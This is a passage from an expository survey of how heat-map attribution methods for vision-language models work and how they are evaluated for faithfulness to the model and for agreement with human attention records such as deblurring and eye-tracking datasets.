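# Testing heat-map explanations of vision-language models by faithfulness and by agreement with human attention

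## How heat maps for vision-language models are made and what they claim

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and generates text. Given a photograph and the question "What kind of tennis court is this?", it may answer "This is a clay court." A heat map, also called a saliency map, is the usual way to show which parts of the photograph the model relied on. A procedure called an attribution method computes scores for the parts of the image, and the heat map is a coloured layer over the image that is warmest where the scores are highest. There are many attribution methods, and they can give quite different maps for the same answer.

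Researchers judge these maps in two main ways. To test faithfulness, they change the marked regions and see whether the model's output changes. To test agreement with human attention, they compare the map with a record of where people looked when answering the same question. The conclusions either test can support depend on what the map's numbers represent, which in turn depends on how the model gets from an image to words.

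### From image to answer

A typical VLM has three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. A visual token is a vector that the language model receives for a patch or a group of neighbouring patches.

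According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, giving a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, so 256 visual tokens enter the prompt. Each token represents a square of 56 × 56 pixels, and a heat map built from visual tokens cannot be finer than that, even if resizing makes it look smooth. Models that use the Qwen3.5 design, such as the one in the *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026), also merge neighbouring patches.

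A visual token also contains information from outside its own square, because patches exchange information inside the encoder. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the resulting tokens as capturing global structure and local detail. A high score for the token at the net is therefore weaker evidence about the net than the heat map suggests.

The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its input at each step is a single sequence, usually the visual tokens followed by the prompt and the answer so far. *CWCD* (2026) uses this layout to generate medical reports. A stack of layers (34 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3) updates the vector at every position. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it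 to the sequence and starts the next step.

The model passes information between positions through attention. In each layer, the model computes weights for each position, one for every position it may draw on. The weights sum to one, and the model uses them to mix information from those positions and add the result to what the receiving position already holds. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. These attention weights are internal to the model, and their name does not imply that they resemble human attention.

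Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heat maps as claims about which parts of the input were more relevant than others to the model's decision. On this reading, a hot patch on the ground in the map for the word "clay" means that the model relied on the ground for that word. They point out that such a claim depends on what they call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently of the rest. They do not endorse this assumption, which fails, for instance, when two regions matter only in combination.

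### Attention weights and attention rollout

The map that takes the least computation uses raw attention weights. One reads the weights that the model gave to the visual tokens at the position where it produced "clay", averages them over heads and lays them out on the patch grid. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) does this for models that interpret charts, combining the weights of all heads and layers. The method needs only one run of the model, but it requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used on models that a company offers only through an interface.

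After a few layers, each position holds a mixture of information from its own token and others, so a large attention weight on it is only weak evidence of which input the information came from. To measure this problem, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer text model to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They then blanked out each input word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation between attention weights and these changes was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

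Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the mixing back to the input. Let $W$ be a layer's attention matrix, averaged over heads, in which row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to all the others. Because a position also keeps what it already held, rollout adds the identity matrix $I$ and rescales:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer to the first, $A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$, adds up the contributions of every path that information could have taken. If 0.4 of the answer position's content comes from a word in the prompt, and 0.5 of that word's content came from a patch one layer earlier, that path adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the patch's score.

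Rollout raised the last-layer correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. On a different text model, which classifies the sentiment of sentences, Abnar and Zuidema compared the weights with gradients instead, and rollout raised the correlation only from 0.09 to 0.13. They also warned that their analysis covered only models in which every position can draw on every other. In a model that generates text, later positions are hidden from earlier ones, so the early tokens receive extra attention, which biases rollout towards them. In a VLM, the early tokens usually represent the image. *AtMan* (2023), which introduced a rival method, tried rollout on a generative model and found large artefacts at the last two image patches, possibly from the same cause.

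Rollout disregards the output distribution, a more basic limit that *AtMan* also points out. At a given position, the map is the same for "clay", "grass" and "hard" because the calculation doesn't use the token the model chose.

### Gradient-weighted maps

A gradient supplies that reference. It states how fast a chosen output, such as the logit of "clay", would rise or fall if one changed an internal number slightly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used gradients for convolutional networks, the standard image models of the time. A layer of such a network produces a set of grids $A^k$, each responding to one kind of visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the chosen score $y$ over the $Z$ cells of each grid, which gives the pattern a weight $\alpha_k$, and then adds up the grids with these weights:

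$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map keeps only the regions that support the answer. Computing it takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass. On the networks of 2016, the map was a coarse 14 × 14 grid.

The map depends on the answer. For a photograph of a fire hydrant and a question about its colour, Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for several possible answers. The map for "red" highlighted the lower part of the hydrant, the map for "yellow" highlighted its cap, and the map for "yellow and red" highlighted all of it. They also ran early forms of the tests for faithfulness and agreement with human attention. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with maps made by hiding patches was 0.254, which was weak but better than the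 0.168 to 0.220 of the older methods compared. Its rank correlation with human attention maps for visual questions was 0.136.

Language models have no convolutional grids in their layers, and Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, applied gradients to the attention weights instead. For each layer they multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to it, drop the negative products and average over heads:

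$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big]$$

A weight now counts only if the position drew on that token *and* drawing on it more would have raised the score. The method then keeps a running table $R$ of how relevant each token is to each other token. The table starts as the identity matrix, since at first each token contains only itself, and every layer updates it:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}\,R$$

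The map is the row of $R$ for the position that produces the answer, keeping only the entries for visual tokens. Over all layers, $R$ is the product $(I+\bar{A}_L)\cdots(I+\bar{A}_1)$. Apart from scaling, this is rollout with gradient-weighted attention in place of plain attention. Models that process text and image in separate streams need further update rules, which Chefer and colleagues also supply.

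The maps were tested on 10,000 samples from a visual question answering dataset by removing image tokens in order of relevance. In one of the models, LXMERT, accuracy held up well after more than 80% of the image tokens were removed, starting with the lowest-scoring, but fell steeply when the highest-scoring were removed first. Even with no image tokens left, accuracy stayed above zero, because the question alone often allows a reasonable guess. A map of the image therefore can't always show everything that contributes to an answer.

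### Maps from hiding parts of the image

Perturbation methods change the image and measure how the model's output changes, without using the model's internals. One such method is occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid the dog's face in a photograph of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped and "tennis ball" became the most probable label.

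A region's occlusion score measures how much support for the answer drops when only that region is hidden. If the image shows two clay courts side by side, hiding either one may change nothing, so both score close to zero even though the model used them. The number of model runs grows with the number of grid cells. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports 65 runs for an 8 × 8 grid, one for each cell and one for the intact image.

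Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once and at random. They draw a mask of 7 × 7 cells, each visible with probability one half, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, shift it by a random amount and run the model on what remains. The score of a pixel $\lambda$ is the expected output over all masks $M$ that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\big]$$

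Here $I$ is the image and $f$ is the probability of the answer. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) restates this as the mean prediction when a given pixel is included. Because the rest of the image keeps changing, a region can receive a score even where another region could replace it, as with the two courts. The method needs many runs. The original experiments used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for the other, and some maps were still noisy. *AtMan* estimates that two related methods, LIME and SHAP, would take several hundred thousand runs on a large language model.

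All of these methods also depend on the baseline image, which supplies the replacements for the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval piece of photograph on a plain canvas as a balloon. The output then reflects the shape of the piece as well as its content.

| Method | Access it needs | Runs for one map | What a region's score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
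| Raw attention weights | Attention weights | One forward | How much the answer position draws on the region's token in the chosen layers |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | One forward | The share of attention paths that lead back to the region, whatever the answer |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients | One forward, one partial backward | How far visual patterns in the region raise the chosen answer's score, by a linear approximation |
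| Relevancy propagation | Attention weights and gradients | One forward, one backward per explained token | Attention paths to the region, counting only attention that raises the score |
| Occlusion | Output probabilities | One per cell, plus one | Loss of probability when only this region is hidden |
| RISE | Output probabilities | 4,000 to 8,000 in the original tests | Average probability when the region is visible and about half the image is hidden |

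### Why a generated answer is harder to explain than a label

An image classifier produces one score for "dog", and the map explains that score. A VLM produces a new set of scores for every token it writes. A token-level map explains one token in an answer such as "This is a clay court, which slows the ball." The word "clay" presumably depends on the picture, while "court" follows almost automatically from the question. A response-level map covers the whole answer, which requires deciding how much each token should count. In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) proposes one such weighting and observes that the model's visual focus shifts as it writes a free-form answer.

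Text tokens also carry image information. The words of the question come after the visual tokens in the sequence and take in information from them, layer by layer, before the answer begins. The answer position can then get the colour of the ground from the word "court" in the question, with little direct attention to the ground itself. Rollout and relevancy propagation trace such indirect paths within one generation step. Another indirect path runs through the words the model has already generated. Once it has written "clay", it can produce "slows the ball" from that word alone, so a map for "slows" may be nearly blank even though the sentence would have been different if the image had shown a grass court.

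Masking does not avoid this problem. When Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to captions, they measured the probability of each word given both the masked image and the preceding words of the caption. After "A horse and", a language model can predict "carriage" with little information from the picture. Low scores for the carriage could mean that the model did not use that part of the image, or that the preceding words had already made "carriage" likely.

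Methods that work through the layers do worse in deeper models. Abnar and Zuidema validated rollout mainly on models with six layers. Shen reports that in current models, which are much deeper, propagation amplifies noise into checkerboard patterns, and that relevancy propagation has the same problem. Perturbation avoids this problem, but each run takes more compute when sequences are long. If the written answer stays fixed, a single masked run gives the probabilities of all its tokens.

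### The dispute over attention weights

Attention maps are quick to compute and look sensible, and researchers used them as explanations for years before testing them closely. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention weights in text models, most of them recurrent networks with a single attention layer over the words. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

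Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the average correlation (Kendall's τ, which compares rankings) was 0.37 between attention weights and gradients, and about 0.30 between attention weights and the effect of leaving a word out. On one set of newsgroup posts, both were around 0.1. In a negative review, the model put its weight on "waste", but Jain and Wallace found that putting the weight on "was" gave the same output. There were exceptions, such as hospital notes in which a few words are enough to tell whether a patient has diabetes. Correlations were also much higher, at 0.65 or more on most datasets, for a simple network that processes each word separately before attention. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network blends the words first, so that a weight on one position is partly a weight on its neighbours. If so, the problem is probably worse in VLMs, which blend their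 inputs far more thoroughly.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the experiment was too free in choosing alternative attention weights. A trained component of the model computes the weights, so replacing them by hand, separately for each example, does not show that any trained model would produce such weights. They held that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", because a second explanation does not refute the first.

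Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran a harder version of the test, training whole adversarial models to give the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews, one such model matched the original's performance with clearly different weights. But when they passed the weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation, it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights, and only 0.700 with weights from an adversarial model. The original attention had captured real information about which words matter, but on another dataset, about anaemia, the adversarial weights worked just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they conceded that their results should worry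 anyone who looks to attention for the one true explanation.

On the question of what a VLM relied on, later evidence mostly supports Jain and Wallace. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) took visual questions and removed the 10% of image regions with the highest attention weights. In many cases the model became more confident of its answer, so the highlighted regions had been lowering its confidence. Raw attention did worst in their tests, and multiplying it by the gradient helped a great deal.

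*AnswerMap* repeated the comparison on a recent model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with questions about text in images that the model had answered correctly. Greying out the 8 highest-scored cells of 64 changed 48.8% of the answers for occlusion, 36.8% for relevancy propagation, 18.8% for attention weights from the best layer, and 9.5% for rollout, hardly more than the 8.2% for random cells. Occlusion had some advantage here because it builds its map by greying out cells, but that does not explain rollout's low figure. Hutchinson and colleagues, however, report that a deletion test supports their attention maps for charts, so the result may vary with the task and with how one combines the layers.

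### Faithfulness and plausibility

A year after this exchange, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They illustrate the danger of mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that looks right but has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

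Checking whether users make better decisions with an explanation does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, even though every highlight would be false. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgement of the explanation nor the correct answers to the task, because both introduce assumptions about what the model *should* use. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model will misdescribe it somewhere.

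The tennis court example shows how a map can be faithful to the model but disagree with human attention. Suppose that people who hear the question "What kind of tennis court is this?" look mostly at the player, as people tend to do with photographs of people, and take in the ground without looking straight at it. The model, meanwhile, answers "clay" because of the orange surface. Hiding the surface would then change the model's answer and hiding the player would not, yet a map that marks the player would agree better with the human record than one that marks the surface. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point about a car on a road, where a test that rewards maps for staying inside the car's outline will penalise a map that correctly shows the classifier using the road. A low agreement score may mean that the map is wrong about the model, or that the model and the people used different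 parts of the picture. Finding out which requires changing the image.

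## Human attention recorded for visual questions

To record human attention for comparison with heat maps, researchers have let people uncover parts of a blurred picture, tracked their eyes with a camera, and asked them to pick the parts that mattered. These records differ, so a heat map's score against one can't be treated as its score against another.

### Uncovering a blurred image

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) introduced VQA-HAT (for "Human ATtention"), the first such collection for visual questions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw a blurred photograph and a question about it. They dragged the mouse over parts of the picture to sharpen them, and going over a part again sharpened it further. The sharpened regions make up the human attention map. About 800 workers produced maps for 58,475 training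 questions and 1,374 validation questions from VQA, a standard collection of questions about photographs. Researchers still score new attribution methods against these maps.

The maps change with the question. For one photograph of a match, workers sharpened the floor when asked "What type is the surface?" and the player and racket when asked "Which game is being played?"

Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers saw only the blurred image and the question, and had to type the answer themselves. They often stopped sharpening too early. For example, a worker asked how many players were visible might sharpen two, answer "2" and miss a third. The second version gave workers the correct answer and asked them to sharpen only as much as someone else would need to answer the question. The third also showed them the original sharp photograph, but workers then had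 to imagine not having seen it.

To choose between these versions, Das and colleagues showed the partly sharpened images to other people and asked them the questions. These people answered 75.2% correctly with images from the version without the answer, 78.7% with images from the version that gave the answer, and 71.2% with images from the version that added the original photograph. People who saw the whole sharp image answered 80.0% correctly. Das and colleagues adopted the version that gave the answer, since its accuracy was only 1.3 points lower than with the whole sharp image.

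A VQA-HAT map thus records what a worker who already knew the answer thought someone else would need to see, rather than gaze. A worker revealing the evidence for "clay" will sharpen the ground, even if people answering the question would not look straight at it. In one respect this makes the maps suitable for testing heat-map explanations, which are also meant to show evidence. However, workers may have left large shapes and colours unsharpened, since these are already visible in the blurred picture. Mechanical Turk also pays workers by the task, which gives them a reason to uncover little.

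### Two ways to score agreement

Das and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation. They shrank both maps to a grid of 14 × 14, or 196 cells, ranked the cells of each map by their values, and correlated the two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $i$, and $n$ is the number of cells, the rank correlation without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

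Suppose a picture has four regions. A person's map ranks them ground, net, player, sky, and a model's map ranks them player, ground, net, sky. The ranks differ by 1 for the ground, 1 for the net, 2 for the player and 0 for the sky. The squared differences add to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/60 = 0.4$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Das and colleagues compared ranks because a single setting can make a model's attention weights more peaked or more even without changing their order. But rank correlation also counts the order of the unimportant cells, which usually far outnumber the important ones. Suppose a worker sharpened 20 of the 196 cells. The other 176 are tied at zero, and Das and colleagues broke such ties by adding tiny random numbers. A model's map that ranked exactly those 20 cells highest would score only about 0.27 on average,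 because most of the human ranking is random. If the worker had sharpened half of the picture, an equally good match would score about 0.75. A low rank correlation can therefore result from the worker sharpening only a small part of the picture, as well as from disagreement between the maps.

Studies of eye movements often use normalized scanpath saliency (NSS), which takes the map's values only at the places people attended to. One subtracts the map's mean $\mu$ from its values, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and averages the results over the $N$ attended places $x_i$:

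$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S(x_i)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

In a 3 × 3 map $S$ with one cell at 9 and the other eight at 0, the mean is 1. The squared deviations are 64 for the hot cell and 1 for each of the others, so the variance is (64 + 8)/9 = 8 and the standard deviation is about 2.83. The standardized value is (9 − 1)/2.83, or about 2.83, for the hot cell and about −0.35 for every other cell. If a person looked only at the hot cell, the map scores 2.83. If they looked once there and once elsewhere, it scores 1.24. If they looked equally often at all nine cells, it scores 0, the chance level.

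Unlike rank correlation, NSS depends on how concentrated a map is. If three cells have the value 3 and the rest 0, a look at one of the three scores only 1.41.

Neither measure accounts for people's viewing habits. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, compared eight measures and found that they rank the same models differently. They recommend NSS, or the Pearson correlation (which compares the maps' values rather than their ranks), for benchmarks in which a model is supposed to reproduce people's viewing behaviour, including its systematic biases. Testing whether a model used the evidence for a particular question requires accounting for those biases separately.

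### The central blob

Das and colleagues tested two models of the time that computed attention weights over the image before choosing an answer. The Stacked Attention Network's maps had a mean rank correlation of 0.249 with the human maps. The Hierarchical Co-Attention Network produces separate maps for the words, the phrases and the whole question, and these scored 0.246, 0.256 and 0.264. Maps from different people for the same question correlated at 0.623. On these figures, the models' agreement with people appears to be somewhat less than half of people's agreement with each other.

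A saliency model trained to predict where people look during three seconds of free viewing had a correlation of 0.497 with human attention maps, although it doesn't use the question. A blob in the middle of the frame, the same for every photograph, scored 0.458, and Grad-CAM scored 0.136.

The blob does well because of centre bias. People tend to look near the middle of an image, and photographers tend to put their subjects there. Another cause, Das and colleagues suggest, is that the people who wrote the questions were looking at the pictures and probably asked about prominent things in the middle. The saliency model's maps correlated with the blob at 0.877, so much of the model's score probably came from centre bias too.

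To remove this effect, Das and colleagues discarded every human map that correlated positively with the blob and rescored the models on the rest. The saliency model's score fell to −0.063, the Stacked Attention Network's to 0.038, and the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network's to 0.062 for words, 0.048 for phrases and 0.114 for the whole question. Das and colleagues found this promising because attention computed for the question now scored higher than saliency computed without it.

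The control is harsh. It keeps only questions whose evidence lies away from the middle, so any map that leans towards the middle loses points, even if it is otherwise informative. Still, very little of the models' agreement remained under this control. A score of 0.26 is low, given that the blob gets 0.458 and people get 0.623 with one another. A score for agreement with human attention means little without both of those figures for comparison.

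### Gaze during visual questions

Eye-tracking avoids the artificial task of sharpening a picture for someone else. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) object in *AiR* that the deblurring maps come from crowdworkers handling blurry images after the fact, and may not show what people attend to while working out an answer. They gave 20 people a headset with a built-in eye tracker. Each person read a question, viewed the image for three seconds, and then answered. The 1,422 questions came from GQA, a collection of questions about everyday photographs with detailed annotations of objects. They kept only crowded scenes in which the objects relevant to the question covered at most 4% of the image, so that people had to search.

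Chen and colleagues recorded gaze and answers from the same people, so they could compare the gaze behind correct and incorrect answers. They broke each question into steps. For example, a question about the bag to the left of the girl in jeans requires finding the jeans, then the girl, then the bag. For each step, they standardized the attention map as in NSS and averaged it inside the box around the relevant object. On steps that read off a property of an object, people who answered correctly scored 4.17 and people who answered incorrectly scored 2.03. The correct group scored higher on all eight kinds of step. Centre bias does not explain the gap, because the overall distribution of gaze was almost the same in both groups (a correlation of 0.997).

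Attention also shifted over time. In the first second, people explored and paid little attention to the relevant objects. In the next second, they attended mainly to the objects relevant to the early steps. In the last second, people who went on to answer correctly moved to the objects relevant to the later steps, while the others' attention drifted away from the relevant objects. A single map per question adds all these looks together, including those at things that turned out not to matter.

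The models of the time scored much lower than people, who as a group scored between 2.2 and 4.0 on the various steps. Attention weights over a regular grid of image cells scored between −0.17 and 0.73, and attention over boxes around detected objects scored between about 1.0 and 3.2. Part of the gain from using boxes comes from the form of the map, because these models can only put weight on objects, and weight on objects raises the score. Chen and colleagues also checked whether attention on the relevant objects correlated with correct answers. For people it did on most kinds of step, with correlations of up to 0.33. For attention over grid cells the correlation was often close to zero or negative, and they concluded that such maps do not reflect how the models reach their decisions.

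In *VQA-MHUG*, Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021) recorded gaze on the question as well as the image. Forty-nine people answered questions from the second version of VQA, with three people for each of 3,990 question-image pairs. They read the question first and then looked at the image for as long as they liked. Sood and colleagues marked each point of gaze with a blurred spot about one degree of visual angle wide and averaged the three people's maps. They also ran a check like the one for VQA-HAT, masking 300 images to show only the regions people had looked at. Two new participants answered 62.4% of these correctly, against 63.9% for the people who had seen the full images, so the gaze maps, like those in VQA-HAT, cover roughly what a person needs to answer.

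The overlap between the datasets allowed Sood and colleagues to compare gaze with deblurring directly. Gaze maps from different people had a rank correlation of 0.769 on the 14 × 14 grid. Their correlation with the VQA-HAT maps for the same questions was 0.612. So the two kinds of record agree fairly well, but a deblurring map predicts a person's gaze less well than another person's gaze does. Gaze also correlated more with the centre, at 0.473 against 0.339 for the VQA-HAT maps on the shared questions. (Das and colleagues reported 0.458 for VQA-HAT, but with a different set of questions and their own central map.)

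Sood and colleagues add that maps recorded with a mouse seem to overestimate the relevant area. Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues had found something similar for mouse-tracking in general in *Saliency Revisited* (2017). Mouse data were more dispersed than gaze data and agreed less from person to person. They were acceptable for training models of human attention but less reliable for deciding which model was better. This matters for a test of agreement because its purpose is to decide which map is better.

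Five leading models from 2017 to 2020 scored between 0.509 and 0.602 for agreement with human gaze. These scores are about twice those of the 2016 models on VQA-HAT, but they were measured against a different target, soft gaze maps. On these maps, people score 0.769 against one another and a central spot scores 0.473, so the models beat the central spot by between 0.04 and 0.13. The most accurate of the five models, which answered 70.2% of the questions correctly, agreed least with human gaze. It was also the only one that used a regular grid, while the other four put their weights on boxes around objects.

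When each model was analyzed separately, agreement with human gaze on the image predicted correct answers for three of the five. Agreement with gaze on the words of the question, which a heat map over the image does not show, predicted correct answers for all five, although it was low for every model. The highest correlation between a model's attention over the words and people's reading was 0.251, and the two versions of the most accurate design had correlations slightly below zero.

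Both eye-tracking collections come from laboratories. *GazeVLM* (Wang, Qi and Chen, 2025) has since used a wearable tracker to record gaze in places such as libraries, museums and shops, for 718 questions about 268 images.

### Gaze and the attention weights of current VLMs

The models in these comparisons chose from a fixed list of answers. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compares human gaze with attention weights in two current VLMs, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B. Of the 49 participants, 22 described 200 photographs aloud and 27 said what a person in each photograph was paying attention to. Both tasks are captioning rather than question answering, but the study's baselines are unusually thorough.

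For each VLM and task, Christian and colleagues selected the attention head whose map best matched human gaze, out of 784 heads in Molmo and 128 in Qwen3.5. They tested that head on images they had not used to select it, so chance matches did not inflate the scores. But the scores describe only the most human-like head, and do not show whether the model's output depended on it.

| Human record and task | People with one another | Fixed central map | Models |
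|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpened regions, visual questions (Das and colleagues) | 0.623 | 0.458 | 0.246 to 0.264 |
| Gaze, visual questions (Sood and colleagues) | 0.769 | 0.473 | 0.509 to 0.602 |
| Gaze, describing the scene (Christian and colleagues) | 0.248 | 0.233 | Molmo 0.234, Qwen3.5 0.163 |
| Gaze, describing someone's attention (Christian and colleagues) | 0.272 | 0.203 | Molmo 0.234, Qwen3.5 0.207 |

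All the figures in the table are rank correlations, but agreement between people was 0.77 in Sood and colleagues' eye-tracking study and about 0.25 in Christian and colleagues', which used the same make of tracker. Sood and colleagues used a coarse 14 × 14 grid, where small differences in position matter less, while Christian and colleagues compared individual people's maps on a 256 × 256 grid. The tasks and smoothing also differed. Agreement between people therefore depends on the dataset and how it was processed, so comparing raw scores across rows would be a mistake.

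When people described the scene, a fixed central map, made by averaging everyone's gaze on the other 199 images, did as well as Molmo. It reached 94% of the agreement between people. To find out what a model's map added to this central map, Christian and colleagues used partial correlation, which measures how far two maps still agree after removing the part of each that the central map predicts. This is less drastic than the method of Das and colleagues because it keeps all the images. Molmo still reached 89% of the agreement between people, recomputed in the same way. Qwen3.5 fell from 66% to 32%, and GBVS, a saliency model that marks whatever stands out from the rest of the image, fell from 92% to 21%. Before the correction, GBVS and Molmo scored almost the same, at 0.229 and 0.234, although Molmo's map held far more information about the particular photograph.

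Objects influence where people look as much as the centre of the image does. When people had to say what someone in the picture was attending to, a mask that simply marked every person in the photograph matched human attention 98% as well as people matched each other, and better than either VLM did.

Christian and colleagues also trained four small captioning models, whose results show a weakness of rank correlation. One of them, which generated captions with an older recurrent network, reached 89% of the agreement between people in both tasks. Yet its attention was almost perfectly even, spread over the equivalent of 195 of 196 patches, while people's gaze concentrated on about 18 to 26. It scored well because rank correlation depends only on the order of the weights, and the tiny differences between them happened to put them in roughly the right order. Blurring the four models' maps also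 raised their scores, by between 3.5 and 14.4 percentage points on the same scale. Smoothing a heat map to make it look better may therefore also raise its agreement with gaze, with no change in the model.

### Searching and free viewing

Another way to control for fixed habits of looking is to change the task but keep the image the same. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, used gaze data from two groups of ten people who had viewed the same 4,887 photographs. One group searched each image for an object such as a bottle or a sink, while the other viewed it freely to prepare for a memory test. The object was present in 2,474 of the images. The other 2,413 showed scenes where it would have been plausible, such as a kitchen without a sink.

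Zhang gave corresponding instructions to two VLMs, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. For the search, Zhang told the models to point to the object if it was clearly visible, and otherwise to list the places they would examine before deciding. For free viewing, Zhang asked for the places they would naturally look at while memorizing the scene. Zhang collected 20 replies per image and instruction, kept up to five coordinates from each, and smoothed these points into a map. Zhang then computed the Pearson correlation between this map and the gaze map from each group of people.

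How well Qwen's maps fit human gaze depended on the goal it was given. When the object was present, its search maps correlated at 0.73 with the gaze of people who were searching and at 0.15 with the gaze of people viewing freely. Its free-viewing maps correlated at 0.48 with free viewing and at 0.35 with searching. If the model had only a general idea of where people look, its maps would fit both groups about equally well under either instruction. A central blob cannot produce this reversal either, because it stays the same under both instructions.

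Zhang also built maps from attention weights. For the search, these maps show the attention to each visual token from the word for the object in the prompt, minus the attention from the rest of the prompt. For free viewing, Zhang used the word "remember" instead. The table gives the correlations for both kinds of map.

| Model and source of its map | Search map, searching people | Search map, free viewers | Free-viewing map, free viewers | Free-viewing map, searching people |
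|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Object present** | | | | |
| Qwen, named points | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Qwen, attention weights | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Gemma, named points | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Gemma, attention weights | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| **Object absent** | | | | |
| Qwen, named points | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Qwen, attention weights | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
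| Gemma, named points | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Gemma, attention weights | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

People who search for a visible stop sign end up looking at it, and the prompt told the model to point at it, which makes the 0.73 less remarkable. Images without the object are a harder test because the model has to judge where a bottle, for example, would be. Qwen still reached 0.45 for the matching goal, against 0.19 for the other. Zhang cites a model trained on these gaze data that reached 0.68 for searches with the object present, 0.54 with it absent, and 0.59 for free viewing. Qwen scored higher than that model only when the object was present, apparently without any training on gaze. Such training can raise agreement directly. In *Gaze-VLM* (2025), it raised the share of a model's ten most attended patches that fell within people's gaze from 42% to 68%.

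Where the goals matched, the maps from attention weights always agreed less with people than the maps from named points did, even though Zhang had used 54 pilot images to pick the layers that best fitted human gaze for the search. Zhang read the weights while the model was processing the prompt, before it had written anything, so they may not reflect what the model took from the image later. The crossover still appeared in the attention weights too, for both models.

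Zhang asked the models where they would look, and they named points after receiving the whole image, so the points are not a heat map in the usual sense. On images without the object, Qwen often concluded in its written reasoning that the object was absent and only then listed places where it might have been, so it can't have relied on that list to reach the conclusion. The high correlations are good evidence that these models can predict where people look for a given purpose, but they don't show where in the image the models' own answers come from.

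Two other differences between the models and people support the same conclusion. People's gaze was biased towards the centre under both instructions, while the models' points were biased that way only for free viewing. In the search task, the order in which a model listed its points matched the order in which people looked only slightly better than a random shuffle of the same points did.

### Drivers' gaze and hand-picked patches

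*Mind the Gap* (Ryu and Wallraven, 2026) extended the comparison to video. Thirty licensed drivers watched two-second clips from 100 traffic videos and judged whether an accident was about to happen, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Half of the videos led up to an accident. The drivers' gaze patterns agreed well, with Pearson correlations of 0.71 to 0.75 and an NSS of 1.27 to 1.46, depending on the type of video and how close the event was.

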